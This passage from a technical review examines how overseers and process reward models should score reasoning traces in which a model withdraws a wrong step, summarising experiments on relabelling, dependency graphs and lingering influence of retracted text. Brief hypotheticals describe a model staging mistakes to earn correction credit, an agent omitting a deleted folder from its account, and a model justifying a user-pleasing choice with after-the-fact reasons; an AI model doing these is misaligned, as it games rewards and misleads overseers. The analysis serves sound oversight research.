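Xie and colleagues used hard labels with K = 8 and compared them with human labels from the PRM800K dataset. They repeated the test with seven models writing the continuations. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model, relabelling raised the F1 score from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.682, so about three labels in ten still disagreed with the human ones. Across all seven models, F1 rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points when a 7-billion-parameter model did the relabelling.

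They also trained process reward models on the labels. In the most elaborate version, the model repeatedly rescored its own training data and replaced the original label with its own score wherever the two differed widely. The table shows how well each model located errors on ProcessBench, and how often it picked a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

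| Training | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Relabelled data | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Relabelled data and repeated rescoring | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The improvement in locating errors is large, but the best version was no better at choosing answers than taking the most common answer among the eight candidates, which can be done without reading any steps. The most common answer was right 75.8% of the time. When a smaller model wrote the candidates, the most common answer did slightly better than the process reward model, at 66.3% to 65.4%. The experiment gives little reason to read the steps when the only task is to choose among answers to problems like these.

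Xie and colleagues did not use their process reward models in reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how the better labels would affect training. Better labels also don't determine how much a withdrawn step should count. Relabelling tends to mark s2 as wrong, correctly, but a process reward model that learned this could still mark down trace A for a mistake that the reasoning model later repaired.

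### Measuring the change at each step

Another way to keep later repairs from flattering a wrong step is to stop the model from thinking any further. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, cut a trace at various points and make the model answer immediately, several times at each point. If A(i) is the share of right answers after step i, the basic reward for that step is

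A(i) − A(i−1)

Suppose that in trace A the share is 0.6 after s1, 0.2 after s2 and s3, and 0.7 after s4. The wrong count at s2 then gets −0.4 and the correction at s4 gets +0.5. A model can't gain much by making mistakes in order to fix them, because most of the credit for each correction makes up for what the mistake lost.

The wrong total at s3 doesn't change the accuracy, so its basic reward is 0. Yue and colleagues found that too many zero rewards make training difficult. When a step leaves the accuracy almost unchanged, they give it a discounted share of the next significant change. With a discount factor of 0.8, s3 would earn +0.4 because the correction follows it. This adjustment brings back a little of the problem that Xie and colleagues describe.

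The method is meant to shorten traces. Yue and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to write too much, since extra text carries no penalty and might prevent a mistake. They had DeepSeek-R1 look for ineffective steps in 500 answers from each of two small models, and it found them in 312 of one model's answers and 279 of the other's. They report that their step rewards made answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. The method still takes all its information from final answers, but like BARL it gives models a reason to limit exploration.

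### Traces A, B and C under the two versions

With an answer key, an answer-only overseer passes A and C and rejects B. It avoids the strict view's false alarm on A but misses the errors in C. If the overseer is only grading a test, passing C may be acceptable, since 67 is the right answer. In training, however, rewarding C would reinforce the calculation 84 − 17 along with everything else in the trace.

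The second version requires an argument that a reader can check without the trace. The verdict under this version depends on how the model writes that argument. The model might copy out the calculation it used or work the problem out again.

| Trace | Answer alone | Argument copies the calculation used | Argument works the problem out again correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67: pass | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67: pass |
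| B | Reject | 84 − 16 = 68, with no valid source for the 84: reject | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, replacing the 68: pass |
| C | Pass | 84 − 17 = 67, with no valid source for the 84: reject | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67: pass |

Asking for the argument therefore solves the problem of trusting the answer, at least in mathematics. Either the overseer sees the faulty calculation and rejects it, or the model supplies a sound one. In the last column, the overseer rightly passes all three answers because each now has a valid argument behind it. But this verdict applies to the rewritten answers, and the original reasoning in B and C was still faulty. If a developer rewards the whole trace because the final argument is sound, training also reinforces the faulty steps.

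### What a sound final argument can leave out

A valid deduction from true premises holds regardless of what the model left out, so readers of the Hirsch proof don't need its history. Most arguments outside mathematics are defeasible, meaning that further information can undermine them, so an omission can change whether a reader should accept the conclusion.

Suppose the coding agent that trusted the documentation about the sorted list sees the results out of order but moves on to another part of the task without comment. Its final argument is "The documentation says the results are in order. So no sorting is needed." The first sentence is true, and the second is a reasonable inference from it. An overseer who checks only these two sentences would pass them, because the out-of-order results that undermine the inference appear only in the exploration.

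An overseer could also ask the agent to list the evidence against its conclusion. This would help if the agent had overlooked the test result when it wrote the argument, but the overseer would still rely on the agent to report what it found.

The written argument may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to recommend one of two suppliers. It picks the one the user seems to prefer, then writes an argument based on price and delivery times. If the figures are right and the comparison is fair, the user has good reasons to accept the recommendation. But the argument is a poor guide to what the model will do next time, when the user's favourite might be the more expensive supplier. Commitment stores can't reveal the model's actual reasons either, since they record only what a speaker has publicly committed to.

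Ignoring the exploration is even riskier for an overseer who monitors conduct, because an agent may act while it explores. Suppose it deletes a folder, realizes this was a mistake and then completes the task another way. Its final argument can be correct in every line without mentioning the folder.

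## The view that a wrong step counts only while something rests on it

On the middle view, an overseer should hold a wrong step against a trace only while the answer, an action or another claim that the model still uses depends on it. A retraction can end that dependence if it is complete, which requires three things:

- The model makes clear which claim it is withdrawing.
- It drops everything that rested only on that claim, or derives it afresh.
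- No later step reuses the claim.

The retraction in trace A meets all three conditions. In traces B and C it fails the second, because the model keeps the 84.

A model can also carry a correction through and then return to the error. Suppose that after s7 in trace A the model added, "Check: 34 − 16 = 18 multiples of 3 are odd, and 50 + 18 = 68." If it then changed its answer to 68, the 34 would count as an error again, because the answer would rest on it. A retraction can itself be a mistake, so the model may reuse a withdrawn claim, but only if it gives a good reason.

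The view also covers wrong steps that the model never withdraws. A false remark in an abandoned line of reasoning doesn't count unless a later step relies on it. But if the model acts on a false claim, the claim still counts even after the model withdraws it, because the action still rests on that claim.

### Why dependence matters

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know which steps it depends on, and a false claim elsewhere in the trace is not a reason to doubt the answer. Truth maintenance systems likewise drop a claim only when none of its justifications still holds. By this standard, trace A passes and traces B and C fail. The first-error rule rejects all three, and an overseer who checks only final answers passes both A and C.

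The view also gives a model a reason to finish its corrections. Under the first-error rule, redoing the sum at s5 earns nothing, and a reward for the final answer can discourage that correction. If the model in trace C had replaced the 84 with 83 but still counted 17 multiples of 6, it would have answered 66 and lost the reward.

### Labels that can recover after an error

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, adapted process reward models to traces in which the model corrects itself. They first tested three existing process reward models on solutions with right final answers, using one set in which every step was correct and another containing mistakes that the model that wrote them had later repaired. The table shows how often each process reward model correctly judged a solution to be right.

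| Process reward model | Repaired solutions | Error-free solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 27% | 79% | 52 points |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 59% | 93% | 34 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

All three were worse at judging repaired solutions, and MathShepherd rejected almost three quarters of them. The two sets contained different solutions, so length or difficulty may explain part of the gap.

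Yang and colleagues then wrote two rules for labelling a step that comes after an error:

- **Error Propagation:** the step is incorrect if it builds on the erroneous steps and neither corrects them nor introduces a new approach.
- **Error Cessation:** the step is correct if it corrects the earlier mistakes or introduces a new approach that contains no error.

A step that contains an error scores 0, the next step, which reasons from the error, also scores 0, and a third step that corrects it scores 1. The first-error rule would score all three steps 0.

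To produce training data, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model to divide its own reasoning into meaningful steps and had it solve competition problems. A stronger reasoning model, given the reference answer and the two rules, scored every step. The researchers used the resulting 1.7 million labelled samples to train a process reward model that scores each step from the text up to that point.

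One of their labelled traces has 11 steps and answers a question about which of five runners had the second highest average speed. At step 5 the model gives Briana's speed as 0.625, when it should be 1.6. At step 6 it ranks the runners using this figure. At steps 7 and 8 it checks its work but repeats the 0.625. The judge scored all four steps 0, including the two checks that left the mistake in place. At step 9 the model finds the mistake, corrects the speed and redoes the ranking, which makes the retraction complete. The judge scored steps 9 to 11 as 1.

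### Labelling traces A, B and C

Applied to the counting problem, the rules give these labels:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| s2 | Incorrect (new error) | Incorrect (new error) | Incorrect (new error) |
| s3 | Incorrect (Error Propagation) | Incorrect (Error Propagation) | Incorrect (Error Propagation) |
| s4 | Correct (Error Cessation) | Correct (Error Cessation) | Correct (Error Cessation) |
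| s5 | Correct (Error Cessation) | Correct | Incorrect (new error) |
| s6 | Correct | Incorrect (Error Propagation) | Incorrect (Error Propagation) |
| s7 | Correct | | |

The 34 at s2 keeps its bad label in all three traces, even though the model withdraws it. Error Cessation exempts only later steps from that label. Xie and colleagues' relabelling method likewise marks a step incorrect if the model later corrects it.

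An overseer who scored each trace by its worst label would therefore still reject trace A. To apply the middle view, the overseer must consider only the steps that the answer rests on. In trace A, these are s1, s4, s5 and s6, which are all correct. In traces B and C, they include s2 and s3.

The judge's instructions also say that the final step scores 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. At s6 in trace C, the model reaches the right answer, 67, from the wrong total of 84. This step scores 0 under Error Propagation but 1 under the final-step rule. A judge that followed the final-step rule would miss the live errors in trace C.

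### How well the labels worked

Yang and colleagues tested their process reward model on the steps of 800 solutions. In this test, precision is the share of the steps a model judged correct that were in fact correct, and recall is the share of all correct steps that the model judged correct.

| Process reward model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
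| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

The new model flagged about 19% of the correct steps, compared with 3% for the Qwen model, which had the next best F1. But 37% of the steps that the Qwen model passed were wrong, compared with 15% for the new one. The new model therefore did better than the Qwen model because it missed fewer errors, although it raised more false alarms. Unlike the Qwen model, the other two models were too strict and rejected more than 60% of the correct steps.

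The results for choosing answers were more mixed. With 64 candidates per problem, the new model picked a right answer for 81.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. On AIME 2024 it tied with MathShepherd at 26.7%. When the process reward models chose among eight candidates for each next step, the new model led by 1.0 percentage point on MATH500 and 3.3 on AIME. In a harder test on traces by a different model, where at most 2 of the 10 candidates for each AIME problem were right, it scored 53.3% and the next best scored 36.7%.

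These comparisons don't isolate the effect of labelling steps after the first error, because the process reward models also differ in their training data. Yang and colleagues tested that effect directly by training one version only on steps up to the first error, and another in the same way but with enough added solutions to match the full version's number of labelled steps.

| Training labels | MATH500, best of 64 (%) | AIME 2024, best of 64 (%) |
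|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2 | 16.7 |
| All steps | 79.2 | 23.3 |

On MATH500, labelling the later steps was no better than labelling the same number of steps from extra solutions. The lead on AIME was one or two problems out of 30. In this test, the later labels helped mainly by providing more training data from each solution.

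The judge's labels also took less computation to produce than Monte Carlo labels. Labelling about a million steps by sampling continuations took 23,040 hours of GPU time. A process reward model trained on those Monte Carlo labels scored 76.0% on MATH500, compared with 78.6% for one trained on the judge's labels for the same solutions. When two models wrote continuations for the same steps, the resulting labels matched only 79% of the time.

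### Dependency graphs

Yang and colleagues' rules refer to errors in "the previous steps" but don't require the judge to work out which steps the current one uses. In trace B, a judge might decide that the error ended at s4 and then pass s6. A dependency graph, in which each step has an arrow to every later step that uses it, prevents this if the arrows are correct. A wrong step counts if a path of arrows leads from it to the answer.

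Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, build such a graph in three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it.
2. The model checks the step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against those premises alone.
3. A program follows the links and marks any valid step with a wrong premise as an "accumulation error".

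At s3 the model correctly adds 50 and 34, so this step is an accumulation error, while s2 is an error in its own right. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of process reward models, is limited to the first error, partly because it is hard to say whether a step that uses an earlier wrong conclusion is itself flawed. An overseer with a graph can address this difficulty by recording that the inference is valid but the premise is false. Checking steps against their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points, although the solutions came from a model that doesn't produce long, self-correcting traces.

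An overseer has to follow every link in the chain. In trace B, one link leads from the 34 to the 84, and a second leads from the 84 to the answer. *Grounded Continuation* compared following every link with looking only one link ahead, using 64 cases in which one premise was withdrawn. Looking one link ahead found exactly what depended on that premise in 13 cases, while following every link did so in all 64. However, the correct links were supplied in advance.

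*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to long traces on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks. A language model classifies each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result or pruning a branch. An ordinary program then applies these operations to a tree. Pruning closes a claim and everything below it, so the program can detect when a model later derives something from a hypothesis it has rejected.

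In one puzzle, a standard process reward model missed a step that contradicted the case under consideration, then flagged the correct retraction 22 steps later. Four experts reviewed steps that ARBOR and the process reward model had flagged as unsupported deductions, and confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags and 9% of the process reward model's. Most wrong answers, but few right ones, depended on derivations that earlier results in the reasoning did not permit, which supports judging errors by what depends on them.

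ARBOR needs a program that can determine whether a branch can still lead to a solution. This limits it to tasks with checkable answers and a finite number of possibilities, so it doesn't cover mathematical proofs, open-ended questions or the work of most agents.

### A graph-based reward

Of the 2026 methods, the one in Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* has the most evidence from training. It turns each trace into a graph and uses a language model to compare pairs of traces on the same problem. The model assesses the quality of individual steps mainly along the path from the start to the final answer, and separately assesses the overall structure, including unnecessary branching. A mistake on an abandoned branch can therefore count as wasted effort without counting as a flaw in the argument.

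A smaller model learned from 103,000 of these comparisons to give each trace a quality score, q. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

r = v × (1 − α + α × S(q))

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S converts q to a number between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. Trace B would earn 0. Traces A and C would both earn at least 0.8, but a higher quality score would put A ahead. If q were 2 for A and −2 for C, their rewards would be about 0.98 and 0.82.

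Across three models, this reward raised average scores by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points more than a reward for right answers alone. Choosing among 16 traces by quality score also raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.7% to 64.0%. The quality score also covers qualities such as concise wording and efficient structure, so these gains can't be attributed to the treatment of withdrawn steps alone.

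### Inferring dependence from prose

Traces seldom show which earlier steps a new step uses, so critics can object that the middle view depends on guesswork. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well models find these premises. On problems from the MATH dataset, GPT-4o found 89.8% of them, but only 69.4% of the premises it listed were genuine. Missing a link can hide an error that later steps still rely on, and listing a false one can cause a false alarm. If a model finds each link 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all the links in a five-link chain only 59% of the time.

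Retractions are especially easy to misread. At s4, the model mentions the 34 to refute it. If an overseer recorded s2 as a premise of s4, trace A would contain a path from the wrong 34 through the correction to the answer, and the overseer would fail a sound trace.

The usual format for premises can also lose information. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) both ask for a minimal set of premises for each step. If a claim has two independent justifications, one minimal set records only one. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) tells the model extracting the graph to keep a single path when a trace contains two equivalent solutions. If the recorded justification later fails, an overseer may reject an answer that the other justification still supports.

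The best reply is that the alternatives also make assumptions about dependence. The first-error rule treats every later step as depending on the error, while checking only the final answer treats a right answer as depending on no error. An imperfect estimate can improve on both, particularly if it shows where it is uncertain. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has the model give each link a confidence between 0 and 1, with lower values for links that are only implied. An overseer could then send a trace for human review when the verdict depends on a doubtful link.

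### Relying on a model as judge

In most of these methods, a language model judges the steps or identifies the links between them, so its errors affect the verdict. In Yang and colleagues' study, human checkers accepted 96.3% of the step scores from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better. But if mistakes were independent, a judge that scored 96.3% of steps correctly would get every step of a 13-step solution right only about 61% of the time. The judges in the study also had the reference answer, which a user with a new question lacks.

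Some of the labels used to test the new process reward model came from o1, with manual annotation as a cross-check. o1 is also the example used to illustrate how the training data was scored. If the test and training labels share o1's mistakes, the F1 of 0.828 is too high.

People can apply this kind of rule fairly consistently. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a later step as wrong if it contains a new error, uses an earlier error as a premise or reinforces it. A step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct. Two people agreed on more than 95% of error positions in a sample of 200 traces about audio recordings, though two language models had already agreed on these traces. Models did less well. The best one tested averaged 74.0% balanced accuracy across six types of error, where guessing gives about 50%. Zhao and colleagues also found that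 models may be biased when they judge their own traces.

Judges may also treat too much as withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes a case in which a candidate lost its priority but still had the highest score. Some models removed the candidate from the comparison and chose another. A judge that made the same kind of mistake might treat the 50 in the counting problem as withdrawn along with the 34.

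ARBOR reduces the judge's role by having the language model only classify steps, which it did with an accuracy of at least 0.89 on each task. A separate program updates the tree and always gives the same result for the same classifications. A misclassified step can still corrupt everything that follows from it, but a person can find and correct that step without judging the whole trace again.

### Staged mistakes and repairs

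If a model gets credit for corrections, it might learn to make mistakes in order to correct them. Whether this increases its reward depends on how the overseer combines the labels. A clean solution to the counting problem would have five correct steps (50, 33, 83, 16 and 67). Trace A also has five correct steps, plus two incorrect ones. If the reward is the average label, the clean solution scores 1 and trace A scores 0.71. If the reward is the sum, both score 5, and the model could raise trace A's score above the clean solution's by splitting the correction at s4 into two steps.

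The bad label on the withdrawn step therefore removes the incentive only if the reward depends on that label. A reward that sums 0s and 1s also encourages padding. In the trace about the runners, the judge gave step 10 a score of 1, though it only repeats the corrected ranking.

Explicit formats for self-correction could make it easier for models to stage corrections. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for training models to mark the previous step as wrong and replace it with a corrected one. This shows what the model is withdrawing, but if each correction earned a bonus, a model could also write wrong steps on purpose and then correct them.

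An overseer can avoid rewarding staged repairs by capping the reward for the whole trace, as Zhang and colleagues do. Under their formula, no number of successful corrections can raise the reward above 1, and unnecessary detours may lower the quality score. The overseer could also use Yue and colleagues' method, in which a correction mostly earns back what the mistake lost. Yang and colleagues used their process reward model to choose answers and guide searches, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether a model trained on these labels would learn to stage mistakes.

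## Whether withdrawn steps still influence the answer

On the middle view, an overseer can disregard a wrong step once the model has fully withdrawn it and nothing still in use depends on it. But withdrawn steps usually stay in the model's context, so a wrong claim could affect the answer even if no later step uses it as a premise. For instance, it could lead the model back to the same faulty approach.

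Experiments have found that text a model has recognised as wrong can still mislead it. Conversely, a retraction can make a model give up a conclusion it should have kept.

### Why disowned text can still act

In a language model, attention sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. A retraction such as "no, that's wrong" adds text that can counter the withdrawn claim, but the claim itself stays in the text that attention covers.

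In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case of this competition. They gave models a series of updates to the same variable, such as a user's preferred diet, and asked for its current value. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, 331 of which were earlier values of the variable. It made almost no mistakes on equally long texts without updates, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

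When the model answered with an old value, it still had the current one available. In these failures, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. But the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers. Redirecting attention towards the current value eliminated most of the errors.

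They explain the effect with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention on its position. For one current and one old value, with attention scores s(current) and s(old),

P(current) ÷ P(old) = exp((s(current) − s(old)) ÷ T)

where T is a scaling constant. Suppose a trace on the counting problem states the wrong 34 four times and the correct 33 once, and the 33 scores higher by exactly T. The 33 then gets about 2.7 times as much attention as any single 34. But the four 34s together get 4 ÷ (4 + 2.7), or about 60% of the total, so this simplified model would still write 34 more often than 33.

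The wording of a retraction may matter for the same reason. A remark like "No, not 34" repeats the wrong number, often just before the model needs the right one. In another test, the dialogue repeated an old value and said explicitly that it was no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value 14.8% of the time when this reminder was further from the question and 36.7% of the time when it was closer. GPT-4o, a larger model, never did so in this test.

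### Failed branches and wrong answers

The dialogues contain updates from a user, whereas a reasoning model abandons its own work. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, examined such work in ten models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned each trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The researchers' main measure is the failed-step fraction:

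failed steps ÷ all steps

A "failed" step here is one the model abandoned, whether or not it was wrong. A trace with a failed-step fraction of zero can still end in a wrong answer.

Hard questions tend to produce both more failed attempts and more wrong answers, so the two could be correlated even if the attempts did no harm. Feng and colleagues therefore compared each trace only with others on the same question. Traces with a smaller fraction of failed steps more often led to the right answer, in all ten models and both subjects. Shorter traces and those with less review of earlier steps also tended to do better, but less consistently.

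The failed-step fraction also helped to choose between answers. The researchers generated 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and, for each problem, picked the trace with the lowest fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the failed steps without seeing the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so the gains probably didn't come from Claude solving the problems itself.

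Feng and colleagues describe this result as causal evidence, but choosing a finished trace doesn't change anything in it. The method would work equally well if failed branches were only a symptom of something else, such as an early misreading of the problem.

### Deleting the failed branch

A second experiment did change the traces. The researchers took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B, all with wrong final answers. They cut each trace at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

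| Model and branch | Branch kept (%) | Branch deleted (%) | Branch summarised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that mistakes still have some influence on models after they backtrack.

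Some of this gain must come from the choice of traces. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at some point and then explores a branch that it abandons. Half of these branches raise its chance to 70%, because the failure ruled something out, and half lower it to 30%. On average the branches make no difference. But among traces that end wrong, 70% contain a harmful branch, since a harmful branch leads to a wrong answer 70% of the time and a helpful one only 30%. New continuations of these traces would succeed

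0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%

of the time with the branch kept, and 50% of the time with it deleted. The experiment would show a gain of eight points even though failed branches did no harm on average.

The example doesn't show that selection explains the whole effect, and the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-R1's last branch is much larger. But we can't know the average harm without making the same edit to traces that ended in correct answers.

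Another useful control would be to delete an equally long passage that wasn't a failed branch, because removing recent text from a trace that is going wrong may help regardless of what that text contains. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed traces by the small model Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces it shows, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low.

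The position of the cut also matters. If it came before the sentence where the model retracted the branch, the continuations started without the retraction, so the experiment would show the influence of a wrong line of reasoning, but not of a retracted one.

### Abandonment at equal length

Li and colleagues got a different result with ARBOR, their program that tracks each trace as a tree. They estimated how each type of fault changed the odds of a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

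| What the model did | Odds ratio of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Abandoned a branch that could still have led to a solution | 1.07 |
| Rejected such a branch for a false reason | 0.87 |
| Derived something from a hypothesis it had already rejected | 0.66 |
| Derived a result that its established results did not permit | 2.90 |
| Committed to an answer that its established results or the task contradicted | 10.12 |

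The faults associated with wrong answers were unsupported steps and unsupported final answers. Abandoning a promising branch barely changed the odds of a wrong answer. Deriving something from a rejected hypothesis, the closest of the five faults to a failed retraction, did not make a wrong answer more likely, but it did raise the odds of running out of space before answering by a factor of 1.42.

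These figures conflict with the failed-step fraction result less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues counted every abandoned attempt, including those the model was right to abandon, while the first row covers only branches that were still viable. If failed branches do harm by making traces longer, comparing traces of equal length could also hide some of that harm. The figures also come from only one model, Qwen3-8B.

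The same study offers some evidence that explicitly rejecting a branch helps keep the model from returning to it. On every task where Li and colleagues could measure it, the model returned to rejected branches far less often than to merely abandoned ones. This helps when the rejection is right, but after a wrong rejection the model may spend much of the trace searching elsewhere, with a median of 37.5% of its tokens.

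### Drafts that the model knows are wrong

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of wrong reasoning more directly by adding it to the prompt. They tested 11 models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted each problem first with no draft, then with one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt and an instruction to verify them. The drafts came from three of the stronger open models, and the problems were ones those models solved on some attempts but not others.

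| Model | AIME 2025, no draft (%) | AIME 2025, one wrong draft (%) | HMMT 2025, no draft (%) | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B lost far more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, and nothing on some problem sets. Their figures are less certain than they look, because only 13 problems qualified from AIME and 21 from HMMT, another mathematics competition for schools. One AIME problem is worth 7.7 points, which is more than GPT-5 lost.

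The drafts also affected how models approached a problem. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24, so the researchers could write each attempt as a tree and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. With the numbers 8, 2, 5 and 1, for example, the wrong draft (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) = 36 differs from the solution (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) = 24 by a single change. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote expressions closer to it than models that started fresh. Staying close to the draft would help in this example, but if no solution resembled the draft, it would keep the model trying expressions unlike any solution.

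When the researchers repeated the test but told the model in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned it against copying, accuracy still fell substantially on every task they reported except a test of general knowledge. They also looked separately at attempts in which the model itself had concluded that the draft was wrong. In these attempts, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on its AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% with no draft. The two figures are only roughly comparable because these attempts cover a different mix of problems.

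Cheng, Zhu and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft, and to reuse the draft if it found none. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. It also became worse at using correct drafts. The advice to ignore everything connected with an error therefore has drawbacks, because a model can misjudge a draft, and even a wrong draft can contain useful work. When Nemotron-32B kept only the draft steps it considered correct and useful, it scored 92.0% on the HMMT 2025 problems, compared with 80.4% with no draft.

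### From supplied drafts to a model's own steps

A draft in the prompt differs from a withdrawn step because another model usually wrote it, it is a whole solution, and it normally ends with an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests that the answer may matter a great deal. In its experiments, models of 3 and 8 billion parameters received worked solutions in which either the reasoning or the stated answer was wrong. The models were right at least 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and at most 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. Part of the harm from a wrong draft could therefore come from its answer, which most withdrawn steps don't have.

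A label that only marks a draft as wrong is also less useful than a good correction. At s4 in the counting problem, the model gives a reason for rejecting 34 and replaces it with 33. The experiments with labelled drafts don't show how much influence 34 would still have after such a correction.

Tests that attribute mistakes to the model itself are limited in a different way, because nobody withdraws the mistakes. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed wrong answers in the earlier turns of a conversation as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. Performance fell by up to 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding among the three commercial models they tested: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that using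 a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Both results show that uncorrected errors lead to more errors, but not what effect retracting them would have had.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed the unwanted text inside the trace. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding. The models' traces began with one of four kinds of unhelpful thought:

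- rambling that contained no information about the question
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that led to a wrong answer

The researchers left the trace open after the inserted thought so that the model could notice the problem and change course. In a separate test, they asked whether each thought was helpful.

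The larger models recognised reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly when asked, but they usually continued it when it appeared at the start of their own traces. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of thought, by up to 92% of its original level. Larger models didn't always do better. After a short opening about an unrelated question, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

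The gap between recognition and recovery is less clear for reasoning that led to a wrong answer, because the models were also bad at recognising it. This kind of reasoning is the most like the wrong count at s2. A model can't retract an error it doesn't notice, so failure to recover from an unnoticed error isn't evidence that retractions fail.

The researchers also added "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the inserted thought was wrong reasoning or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had with no inserted thought. An extra instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

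The traces suggest why a general "wait" is not enough. The researchers read 30 failed attempts by the largest model, all of which began with a short passage about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details within the wrong line of reasoning. It never noticed that it was answering a different question. An overseer who counted these moments as retractions would credit the model for checks that did not correct its main mistake.

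Later work also separates noticing an error from repairing it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models that were not trained to reason at length, and concluded that they fail mainly because they don't notice their errors as they write. But even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. The models did turn away from wrong paths when the researchers inserted an expression of low confidence.

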